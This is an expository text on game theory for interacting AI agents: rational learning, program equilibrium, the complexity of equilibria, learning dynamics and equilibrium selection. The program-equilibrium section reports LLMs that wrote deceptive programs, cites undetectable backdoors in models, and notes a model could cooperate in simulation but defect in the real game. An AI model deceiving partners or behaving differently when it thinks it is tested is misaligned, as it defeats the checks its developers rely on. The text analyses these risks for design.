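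John Nachbar (1997) proved that this difficulty is widespread. His theorem covers repeated games like matching pennies, the game that Rowena and Colin play, where an opponent can exploit a predictable player. It doesn't cover the reservoir game, where Take is always best in a single season. Suppose player A wins when the pennies match and follows a rule without randomness. If A considers a wide enough range of opponents, one of them works out what A will play next and shows the other side. A loses every round against this opponent. But if A had learned to predict it, A could have matched it and won. So A cannot both learn to predict all these opponents and respond well to them.

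Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found a related conflict when players are unsure of one another's payoffs. They make small random changes to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies. A rational player has a reason to randomise only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it, which is almost never true after these changes. Each player therefore almost always makes a definite choice, which the other could learn to predict and exploit. But a player that acts on its prediction gives its opponent new information, and the opponent may then act differently. Foster and Young conclude that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone.

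For a long time, the only known sets of strategies with a grain of truth were small ones like the prisoner's dilemma example. The main obstacle to a larger set is mutual simulation. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that if program A runs program B to predict it, and B runs A for the same reason, neither ever finishes. A perfect predictor would also face a version of the liar's paradox, since a program could query the predictor about its own next action and then do the opposite.

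The solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above some threshold. The programs can all consult the same oracle, and it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs whichever is less likely. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs each number half the time, so the answers are consistent with its behavior. Randomness makes this possible much as it gives rock-paper-scissors an equilibrium.

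Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a set that contains every strategy a computer program can follow, along with the best responses to beliefs about that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution for the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied. They supply one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

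The construction is consistent with the impossibility results because it violates some of their assumptions. Nachbar assumes that any randomising strategy in the set has a close counterpart that doesn't randomise, which is false here. Foster and Young assume that payoffs can change by arbitrary amounts, whereas the strategies in this set come from a countable list of programs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence players' beliefs enough to make two actions worth exactly the same.

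If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough to ensure that they reach a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which player 1 repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins when the pennies match, so it wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its pattern, but neither tries because each started out almost certain that if it did, it would never earn anything again.

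Thompson sampling avoids this trap. An agent that uses it draws one possibility at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium, even in games they know nothing about at first. But they typically learn only about situations that arise. If two water agents have always shown restraint, neither would have evidence of how the other responds to a violation, even though the expected response makes restraint an equilibrium.

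These theorems show that rational learning can work in principle, but they don't help developers much yet. They give no useful limit on how long learning takes, and a company may not have many seasons to wait. A computer can approximate the oracle better and better, but nobody can tell how good the approximation is at any given moment. The players must also use the same oracle, so they need to have already coordinated on how to predict one another.

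### Reading each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can inspect each other's decision procedures before they act. *Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses a game in which each player submits a program that can read the text of the other programs before choosing the player's action.

In the original reservoir game, with no fine, both companies could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, take." Both agents then restrain and each company gets 4. A company that submits anything else faces an agent that takes, so it gets at most 3. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even though the companies play only once and there is no regulator or payment. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes, as threats of future punishment do in repeated games.

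Requiring the programs' text to match exactly is fragile, however. If one company adds a comment or renames a variable, its program works the same way, but the two texts no longer match, so both agents take. Programs written separately would almost certainly not match, even if both companies wanted to cooperate.

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. It could simulate the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that do this simulate each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) solved this in *Robust Program Equilibrium* with a program that, with a small probability *ε*, restrains without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to this same program and copies the result.

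When two such programs meet, each simulation has a chance *ε* of stopping, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain restrains, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulates, so both agents restrain. With *ε* = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The companies can write their programs in different styles and choose different values of *ε*.

Against this program, one that always takes meets restraint 5% of the time and gets 5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.95 = 3.1, less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. In general it gets 3 + 2*ε*, so restraint is an equilibrium as long as *ε* is at most 1/2. Two programs that always take are still in equilibrium, since neither company can do better than 3 against an opponent that never restrains.

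Simulation is harder with three companies because each program has to simulate two others. At *ε* = 0.05, every run starts 1.9 further runs on average, and the process usually never ends. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by letting the programs use a shared source of random numbers.

Language models can write and read such programs, which makes the idea easier to test. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models submit programs that could see their opponents' code, and let the models revise them over repeated games. Some models wrote cooperative programs, while others wrote programs that maximised only their own payoff or tried to deceive the opponent. Seeing each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, and a company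 has to check the other program carefully enough to catch tricks.

That check is feasible for a few lines of readable code but far harder for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can yet read from the weights what a large model will do in every situation, and testing covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible test of its inputs and outputs will find. For some simple kinds of network, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal the trigger either.

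Companies can confirm that two files of weights are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each, but this is as fragile as other exact matching, because any further training changes the fingerprint even if it doesn't change how the agent treats its partners. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and stored memories, and a company that shares one set of weights could secretly run another. Many developers wouldn't share their weights, because they are trade secrets.

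Simulating the other company's model avoids the need to interpret its weights, but Oesterheld's method requires a program to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A model that can tell the two apart could hold back whenever it thinks it is in a simulation and take water in the real game.

The companies could avoid much of this by having their models write short programs to make the pumping decisions. Each company could then inspect the other's program without examining the model that wrote it. They would still need a way to ensure that the pumps obey the programs, such as a controller that neither company can override.

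## Computing an equilibrium or training agents to reach one

A designer can calculate an equilibrium from the payoffs or let the agents adjust to one another until play settles at one. In the reservoir game, either method takes moments. But if each agent chose among 20 pumping rates in each of 12 months, it would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible schedules, and neither method would be sure to work.

### What it costs to calculate an equilibrium

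In a two-player zero-sum game, computers can find an equilibrium quickly by linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum within linear limits. Other two-player games are harder to solve. A designer who knows which set of actions each player uses with positive probability can find the probabilities by solving simple equations, but there may be too many pairs of sets to try. With 2 actions per player there are 9 pairs, with 10 there are about a million, and with 50 there are about 10³⁰.

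The Lemke-Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, avoids most of this work by moving from one combination to a neighbouring one along a path that must end at an equilibrium. In some games, however, the path is exponentially long. This algorithm led Christos Papadimitriou to define a class of problems called PPAD in 1991.

A PPAD problem is like a search through a huge network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link in and one link out. The network therefore consists of lines and loops. Given a point where one line starts, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. One must exist because the first line has to end somewhere. But the network may have 2¹⁰⁰ points, and the solver has only a short program that lists any point's neighbours. Following the line eventually reaches its end, but nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

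A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2005) that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four or more players. Others soon extended this to three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two in 2006. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational numbers, so the results for those games concern very close approximations.

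*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) gives the full proof for two players. The proof turns a Brouwer fixed-point problem into a game and recovers the fixed points from the game's equilibria. Nash had already turned games into fixed-point problems, so finding an equilibrium is about as hard as finding a fixed point.

Computer scientists more often show that a problem is difficult by proving it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. NP-hardness suits questions about whether a solution exists, but Nash's theorem already guarantees that an equilibrium exists. PPAD-completeness is somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack a fast algorithm, but researchers have searched for one for decades without success.

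### Finding a good equilibrium is harder

Designers usually want a good equilibrium, and finding one is NP-hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with high total payoff, as Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016) recount in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the problem remains NP-hard when the players have identical roles.

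Conitzer and Sandholm's proof turns a logical formula into a game. The game always has a fallback equilibrium that is easy to find, but it has a better one only if the formula can be true. An algorithm could therefore find the fallback, and the designer still wouldn't know whether the agents could do better.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium is of limited help. In an *ε*-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than *ε* by switching, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Deligkas and colleagues report that the best fast algorithm at the time guaranteed an *ε* of 0.3393. In the original reservoir game, an agent gains 1 by abandoning mutual restraint, which is 0.2 on the rescaled payoffs. Mutual restraint would therefore count as an approximate equilibrium at this *ε*, even though each company has a clear reason to break it.

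Finding an approximate equilibrium takes longer as the allowed error, *ε*, shrinks. A method by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta searches through strategies that use few actions, and takes time of the order of *n*^(log *n*/*ε*²) for *n* actions. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both *n* and 1/*ε* unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. Deligkas and colleagues showed that, for any *ε* below 1/8, finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the best total payoff also takes more than polynomial time, assuming a widely used conjecture about logical formulas.

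These results all concern the worst case. They make it unlikely that one fast method works for every game, but a particular game may still be easy to solve. For example, computers can quickly solve two-player games with random payoffs, and practical algorithms do well on many test games. However, Chen and colleagues also showed that small random changes to the payoffs would not reliably make hard games easy, so hard games are not just isolated exceptions.

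A designer who starts with a desired outcome can skip the search, because checking a proposed equilibrium is easy. If two agents have 1,000 actions each, a computer only has to compare each agent's proposed action with 999 alternatives. But Conitzer and Sandholm proved that checking that the game has no other equilibrium is also NP-hard, so in a large game a designer may be able to confirm partial implementation but not full implementation.

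### Why training may never settle

Developers usually train an agent on its own payoff and let it react to what the other agents do. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustments don't depend on the other agents' payoffs. It proves that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule based only on current strategies always leads to Nash equilibrium, even among games with only one equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that agents are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

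In one example, three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. The only equilibrium is for every player to choose by tossing a fair coin.

If player 3 gets 1.1 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails, the equilibrium changes. Player 1 must now show heads with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, to keep player 3 willing to randomise, while the others still toss fair coins. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must keep player 1's probability of heads at 0.524 in this game once the players are at that equilibrium. Because player 1's own payoffs haven't changed, an uncoupled rule must also keep it at 0.524 in the original game when the others toss fair coins.

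The same argument works for each player and for any probability near one half, so nothing directly pulls back a player that drifts away from one half. Under a smooth rule, an equilibrium is stable only if these direct pulls add up to a net pull back, and here they add up to zero.

Uncoupled learners know their own payoffs and what the others do. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that this knowledge is enough for rational players to be in equilibrium, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed, but not enough for them to reach it.

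Agents can get around the theorem by using randomness and memory. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, if one exists. Each agent could repeat its action when the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. This is close to blind search. If ten agents have ten actions each and the game has one such equilibrium, a round of random choices has a one in ten billion chance of reaching it.

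*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers deterministic, continuous rules that never move agents away from an equilibrium, and allows agents to know one another's payoffs. A rule counts as convergent only if some measure of distance falls whenever the agents are out of equilibrium and is equal at any two equilibria joined by a continuous chain of others. The paper describes a two-player game with three actions per player in which no such rule meets this definition.

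The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, while the set of all possible strategies has no hole. A convergent rule would have to shrink the whole set onto the loop without moving the loop, which is impossible, just as a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing.

The definition of convergence is strict, however. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule on a disc that moves every point upwards until it reaches the rim, where all the equilibria lie. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but the rule doesn't count as convergent because a small nudge to a point at the bottom of the rim sends it to the top.

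Loops of equilibria are also rare, since most small changes to the payoffs break them up. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that converges by picking an equilibrium and moving straight toward it. Someone has to compute that equilibrium first, so the difficulty moves from training back to computation. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness. A version for approximate equilibria applies to more than a negligible set of games, but it assumes that agents stay put at every approximate equilibrium.

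### What no-regret learning reaches

A no-regret learner, like the human seller in Collina and colleagues' model, does about as well in the long run as its best fixed action would have. In multiplicative weights, a standard method, the agent gives each action a weight and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each round, it gives more weight to actions that would have earned more. For example, it might multiply each weight by 1.1 raised to the power of the action's payoff, so the weight of an action that would have earned 2 rises by 21%.

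In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies of no-regret learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, and poker researchers have used related methods. *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, by Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues, uses a game devised by Lloyd Shapley to show that multiplicative weights can fail to reach an equilibrium in other games.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
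|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third and get 1 on average. Unless the learners' starting probabilities match, even their average strategies drift away from this equilibrium. Each learner eventually plays one action for a while, then switches, and these periods keep getting longer. The players can still do better together than in equilibrium, because they get a total of 3 whenever they avoid the diagonal, compared with an average total of 2 in equilibrium.

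No-regret learners approach a weaker kind of equilibrium than Nash in every game. The frequencies with which they play each combination of actions form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would have gained by using one fixed action throughout. They form a correlated equilibrium if, in addition, no agent would have gained by replacing one action with another whenever it used the first.

Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors and always choose the same action as each other, using each action a third of the time. Every round is a draw. Either agent would also have averaged zero by playing any single action throughout, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent that switched to paper whenever it was about to play rock would have won those rounds, so it isn't a correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that researchers often credit no-regret self-play with reaching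 correlated equilibria when it reaches only coarse ones.

Some uncoupled rules also eliminate the finer kind of regret. Under these rules, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but it may keep moving around within that set. The result can also be bad. In the original reservoir game, where Take is always better for the individual agent, no-regret agents end up taking in almost every season.

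### Correlated equilibrium as a rival target

A designer can also aim for a correlated equilibrium directly by giving the agents a shared signal. Robert Aumann, who introduced the concept in 1974, illustrated it with a version of Chicken.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Swerving then earns an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 4.67, and going straight earns the same average, 7 × 2/3 = 4.67. Both drivers go straight and crash in an average of one in nine meetings.

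Suppose a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only its own part. If both obey, each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average, and neither can gain by disobeying alone. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so on average it gets 4 by obeying and 3.5 by going straight.

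The device can do better by recommending more often that both drivers swerve. Let *q* be the probability that both swerve, and split the rest evenly between the two outcomes where only one goes straight. Each driver then averages 4.5 + 1.5*q*. A driver told to swerve obeys as long as 6*q* + (1 − *q*) is at least 7*q*, so *q* can be at most 1/2. At that limit, each driver gets 5.25. Sometimes recommending a crash would lower this, so 5.25 is the most any symmetric signal can achieve.

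| Arrangement | Average payoff for each driver | Does each driver do best by complying? |
|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss to decide who goes straight | 4.5 | Yes |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67 | Yes |
| Private signal over three equally likely outcomes | 5 | Yes |
| Best symmetric private signal | 5.25 | Yes, but only just |
| Both always swerve | 6 | No |

Correlated equilibria are also easier to calculate. The conditions for agents to follow their recommendations are linear in the probabilities of the joint outcomes, so linear programming can quickly find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, at least when the payoff table is small enough to write down. Finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard because the agents must randomise independently, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

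The drawback is that the agents need a signal they can trust. The recommendations must stay private, because a driver told to swerve would go straight if it learned that the other had been told to swerve too. Trust matters most under the best signal, where a driver told to swerve is indifferent between swerving and going straight. If it suspects even slightly that the other might swerve when told to go straight, it does better by going straight.

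A biased signal is harder to notice. An operator that favours one driver could tell that driver to go straight every time and the other to swerve. The favoured driver would get 7 and the other 2, but the other would still do best by obeying. Companies sharing a signal would therefore need to audit how the operator chooses outcomes as well as whether agents obey. Cryptographic protocols can let two agents generate private recommendations themselves, which removes the operator but requires both agents to run the protocol correctly.

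### Games where equilibrium is easier to find

In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. If agents switch one at a time and only when they gain, the potential rises with every switch, so they never return to an earlier combination of actions. In a finite game, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium.

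The original reservoir game has a potential of 0 when both agents restrain, 1 when one takes, and 4 when both take. Improving moves therefore lead both agents to take, which gives the highest potential but not the highest total payoff. With a fine of 2, the potential is 0 at both equilibria and −1 elsewhere, so the agents stop at whichever equilibrium they reach first.

Agents that switch strategies simultaneously can still cycle. Two drivers in Chicken who both swerve may each respond by going straight, then both swerve again. But Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules converge in all two-player potential games, where one player's payoffs give information about the other's incentives.

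Researchers also often use concave games, in which players choose amounts or proportions and each player's payoff is concave in its own choice, so further changes in one direction never bring increasing gains. Concavity alone doesn't make equilibria easy to compute, because every finite game with mixed strategies is concave, including those whose equilibria are hard to compute. Deriving a formula for the equilibrium requires further assumptions about the game.

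Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, derive one for language models that run social media accounts. Each of *M* accounts chooses how much weight to give to imitating each of several groups of people. If **w**ₘ is the list of weights that account *m* chooses, its payoff is

*α* **a**·**w**ₘ − *β* **w**ₘ·*C***w**ₘ − *γ* Σⱼ **w**ₘ·**w**ⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other accounts. The first term rewards attention, with **a** listing each group's share of the population. The second penalises inconsistency, using a table *C* of how much the groups' answers differ, and the third penalises similarity to other accounts. All accounts share the coefficients *α*, *β* and *γ*, which the platform can influence through its ranking rules.

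If every group receives some weight from every account, the equilibrium is

**w**\* = (2*βC* + (*M* − 1)*γI*)⁻¹(*α***a** − *λ***1**)

for all accounts, except at a few special values of the coefficients. Here *I* is the identity matrix, **1** is a list of ones, and *λ* is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. If the formula gives any group a weight of zero or less, no equilibrium of this kind exists.

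Suppose five accounts can imitate two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the population, with *α* and *γ* both equal to 1. The inconsistency penalty is then the same for every mixture, and the formula gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the platform raises the reward for attention to more than ten times *γ*, every account ignores the smaller group. Wang and colleagues call this political exclusion. A platform could use the formula to predict and avoid it.

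The formula leaves out equilibria in which accounts specialise. In the same example, three accounts could imitate only the larger group and two only the smaller one. Each of the three gets 0.7 − 2 = −1.3 (leaving out the constant penalty) and would get 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 by switching. Each of the two gets −0.7 and would get −2.3 by switching. No account gains by switching, so this is also an equilibrium, and every account does better than the −1.5 it gets under the formula. Wang and colleagues set aside equilibria with zero weights because they treat exclusion as unavoidable there, but in this example each group is represented by some of the accounts.

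To test the formula, Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate political, regional and personality groups and measured how much the models' answers differed. They then varied the coefficients and calculated the equilibrium weights, counting any weight below 0.05 as exclusion. With personality groups, exclusion occurred in 4.5% of the settings for a reasoning version of the model Qwen3-4B and in 0.5% for the ordinary version. Stronger rewards for diversity reduced exclusion in the example they highlight.

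Groups with unusual answers also tended to disappear as the inconsistency penalty increased, even when those groups were large. This follows partly from the penalty's definition. An account that imitates a single group incurs the penalty whenever that group differs from the others, even if the account never contradicts itself.

No language model chose any weights in these tests. The results show what the formula implies for the measured differences between groups, but not whether language models running real accounts would pursue these payoffs or settle at this equilibrium.

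## Choosing one equilibrium among many

An agent that has computed or learned an equilibrium strategy is prepared only for partners that play the same equilibrium. When a game has several, as the reservoir game does with a fine of 2, the agents also need a way to choose the same one. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. It is most severe in repeated games, which can have infinitely many equilibria even when a single round has only one.

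### How many equilibria a repeated game has

If players repeat a game forever and care enough about later rounds, a Nash equilibrium can produce almost any average payoffs that meet two conditions. Some mixture of the game's outcomes must produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than its minmax payoff, which is the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published it.

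The proof relies on threats. The players follow a schedule that produces the chosen averages. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain. In the original reservoir game, the minmax payoff is 3, because an agent can guarantee itself that much by taking. Suppose company A's agent takes alone every fifth season and both agents restrain in the other four. A averages 4.2 and B averages 3.2. If B's agent ever takes, A's agent takes in every season from then on, which leaves B with 3. B therefore does best to follow the schedule, and the same threat from B stops A from taking more often. The same schedule with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium, and so are constant restraint and constant taking.

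A more extreme example has 100 players in a hot room. Each player has a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings. Everyone wants it as low as possible, so the best outcome is for all to choose 30. Yet there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses 99 in every round. In this equilibrium, if anyone sets a dial below the expected figure, everyone chooses 100 in the next round, and they return to 99 once everyone has complied.

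A player who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees for one round. The punishment then heats it by 1 degree for one round, so the player ends up worse off. Refusing to join in a punishment also leaves a player worse off, because it cools the room by 0.7 degrees but counts as a new violation and brings another round at 100 instead of 99. A player who chooses 30 forever faces 99 others at 100, and the temperature stays at 99.3. That is the minmax for this game, so there are equilibria at every temperature from 30 to just below 99.3.

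In this equilibrium, each player punishes anyone who cools the room because the others would punish a player who refused to. If the players started from scratch, none of them would have a motive to introduce such a rule, since they all want the same thing. The folk theorem concerns only whether the rule would last once everyone expected it.

Another objection is that two players could break the equilibrium together. If both keep choosing 30, the temperature is 98.6 even when the other 98 players punish them, which is better than 99. Milder equilibria are harder to break because the punishment is further above the normal temperature. It takes three players at 98 degrees and fifteen at 90.

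The equilibrium is also fragile because a player who always chooses 99 and never punishes does as well as everyone else while nobody deviates. Such players could become so common that the threat of punishment no longer deters deviation. In addition, a player who sees somebody choose 30 has evidence that not everyone follows the rule, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not account for that evidence.

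These objections make 99 degrees a poor prediction. Designers still have a problem, because agents may inherit a bad convention from their training or from the agents they replace, and no single agent can then improve matters by abandoning it. People get stuck in the same way when a community punishes anyone who fails to enforce a harmful custom. In a repeated game, a designer can therefore infer very little about how well the principals are doing from the fact that the agents are in equilibrium.

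Adding harsher punishments can make this worse. In the repeated reservoir game, the threat of taking is already enough to make constant restraint an equilibrium. If each company could also contaminate the other's supply, an agent could push its counterpart's payoff below 3, and outcomes worse than constant taking would then become equilibria too.

### When each agent plays a different equilibrium

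In Chicken, two drivers collide if each goes straight because it is following a different equilibrium. Repeated games have the same problem. In an asymmetric version of Chicken, if player 1 goes ahead and player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If player 2 goes ahead and player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If both go ahead, each does worse than if it had yielded.

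Suppose the players take turns going ahead over many rounds. Strict alternation gives player 1 an average payoff of 1.75 per round and player 2 an average of 0.5. If they prefer equal payoffs, player 2 can go ahead in twelve of every nineteen rounds and player 1 in the other seven, which gives each an average of about 0.9. Both schedules are equilibria if the players punish departures from them.

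How often each player should go ahead depends on which welfare function the designer uses. In the table, the product is the players' gains multiplied together, where each player's gain is measured relative to what that player would get by always yielding.

| Welfare function | Rounds in which player 1 goes ahead | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All | 5 | −1 |
| Product | Half | 1.75 | 0.5 |
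| Minimum | 7 in 19 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Player 2 might also demand a larger share on the grounds that it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it.

Suppose one company trains its agent to alternate, and another trains its agent to follow the twelve-to-seven schedule. Each agent punishes departures from its own schedule. The schedules soon clash, and both agents go ahead. Each treats the other's move as a violation and responds by going ahead again, so they can spend much of the game in the worst outcome. Both companies wanted a fair agent, but self-play testing would have missed the problem because each agent does well with a copy of itself. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate developers or training runs, could have revealed it.

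The companies could prevent this by agreeing before deployment on a welfare function for both agents to maximise, along with punishments for deviating from it. If they can't agree on that much, they could agree only on how their agents will bargain when the stakes are highest. The agents may also need common priors about each other's private information, because without them they could disagree about which bargain is fair even when they use the same welfare function.

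Some researchers disagree with this argument and think the real difficulty is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. An agent with an accurate model of its partner could respond well to whatever the partner did, even if the partner's strategy wasn't part of an equilibrium. Often only one of the two agents would need such a model. These researchers also think work on equilibrium selection risks producing methods that succeed only between flawless agents.

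Defenders of the equilibrium view reply that companies designing agents, unlike strangers, can agree in advance on features such as a welfare function. They add that two agents that reason perfectly can still choose different equilibria, so the problem doesn't come from imperfect reasoning. The two views lead to different remedies, and designers probably need both. Agreement in advance is better where companies can reach it, but many agents will meet others whose developers have never spoken to theirs.

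### Disagreement about fairness

Much research on cooperation between learning agents uses games with one cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, like mutual restraint in the reservoir game. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) instead studied bargaining problems, where several outcomes are efficient and the players prefer different ones. They found that standard methods for producing cooperative agents often failed in these games when the agents had learned different standards of fairness.

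Their remedy was to train norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard and switch when a partner doesn't share theirs. This substantially increased cooperation, but it also let other agents exploit them. In the asymmetric game of Chicken, if player 2's agent accepts either schedule and player 1's agent accepts only alternating, they alternate and player 2 averages 0.5 instead of 0.9. A company that expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to build an inflexible agent, but two inflexible agents with different standards punish each other. Stastny and colleagues concluded that flexibility can't fully solve the problem, because an agent that avoids more conflicts is also easier to exploit.

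### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Selection should be easier when one equilibrium is better for everyone. Game theorists call such an equilibrium payoff-dominant. In the reservoir game with a fine between 1 and 3, mutual restraint is payoff-dominant, but an agent may still hesitate to show restraint because it gets nothing if the other agent takes.

To see how confident it must be, let *f* be the fine and *p* the probability that the other agent restrains. Restrain is worth 4*p* on average. Take is worth (5 − *f*)*p* + (3 − *f*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 3 − *f* + 2*p*. An agent should therefore restrain only if

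*p* ≥ (3 − *f*)/2.

In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other agent is equally likely to choose either action. Mutual restraint is therefore risk-dominant when the threshold is below 1/2, and mutual taking is when it is above.

| Fine | Probability of restraint needed | Payoff if both restrain | Payoff if both take | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
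|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.5 | Both take |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | Neither |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | Both restrain |

With a fine of 1.5, both agents do far better if they both restrain than if they both take, but each needs to be 75% sure that the other will restrain before it does so itself. Talking beforehand may not make them that sure. Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this, a player who intends to take also benefits if the other restrains (here it gets 3.5 instead of 1.5), so it would promise restraint too.

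Theorists have disagreed about whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should determine which equilibrium is chosen. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995.

Models of learning with occasional mistakes also tend to favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study populations whose members usually choose a best response to recent play but sometimes err. Suppose 100 water agents meet in random pairs and the fine is 1.5. If all of them take, about 75 must restrain by mistake at the same time before restraint becomes the best response. If all of them restrain, about 25 simultaneous mistakes are enough to make taking the best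 response. As mistakes become rarer, 75 at once becomes far less likely than 25, so in the long run the population spends nearly all its time taking. With a fine of 2.5, the two numbers swap and the population spends nearly all its time restraining.

However, agents may never reach the long-run outcome. If each agent errs one time in a hundred, the chance of 25 or more mistakes in a given round is about 1 in 10²⁷. In practice, a large population would stay where it began. The exception is when agents mostly meet a few neighbours, because a small cluster of mistakes can then spread.

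The result also depends on how agents learn. In 1996, Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that populations can reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if agents copy whichever strategy earned the most on average. If two agents restrain by mistake and meet each other, they each get 4, which is more than any taker gets. The other agents then copy them.

These results suggest that a regulator could set the fine a little above 2, which leaves both equilibria in place but makes restraint the safer choice as well as the better one. A fine just above 1 only makes restraint an equilibrium, while a fine above 3 removes mutual taking as an equilibrium.

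### Focal points

Dominance can't single out an equilibrium when several are equally good and equally safe. People often coordinate anyway by choosing whatever stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later asked people to name a year or an English city. Many named their year of birth or their home town, but when the researchers paid people for matching a stranger's answer, most chose the current year and London.

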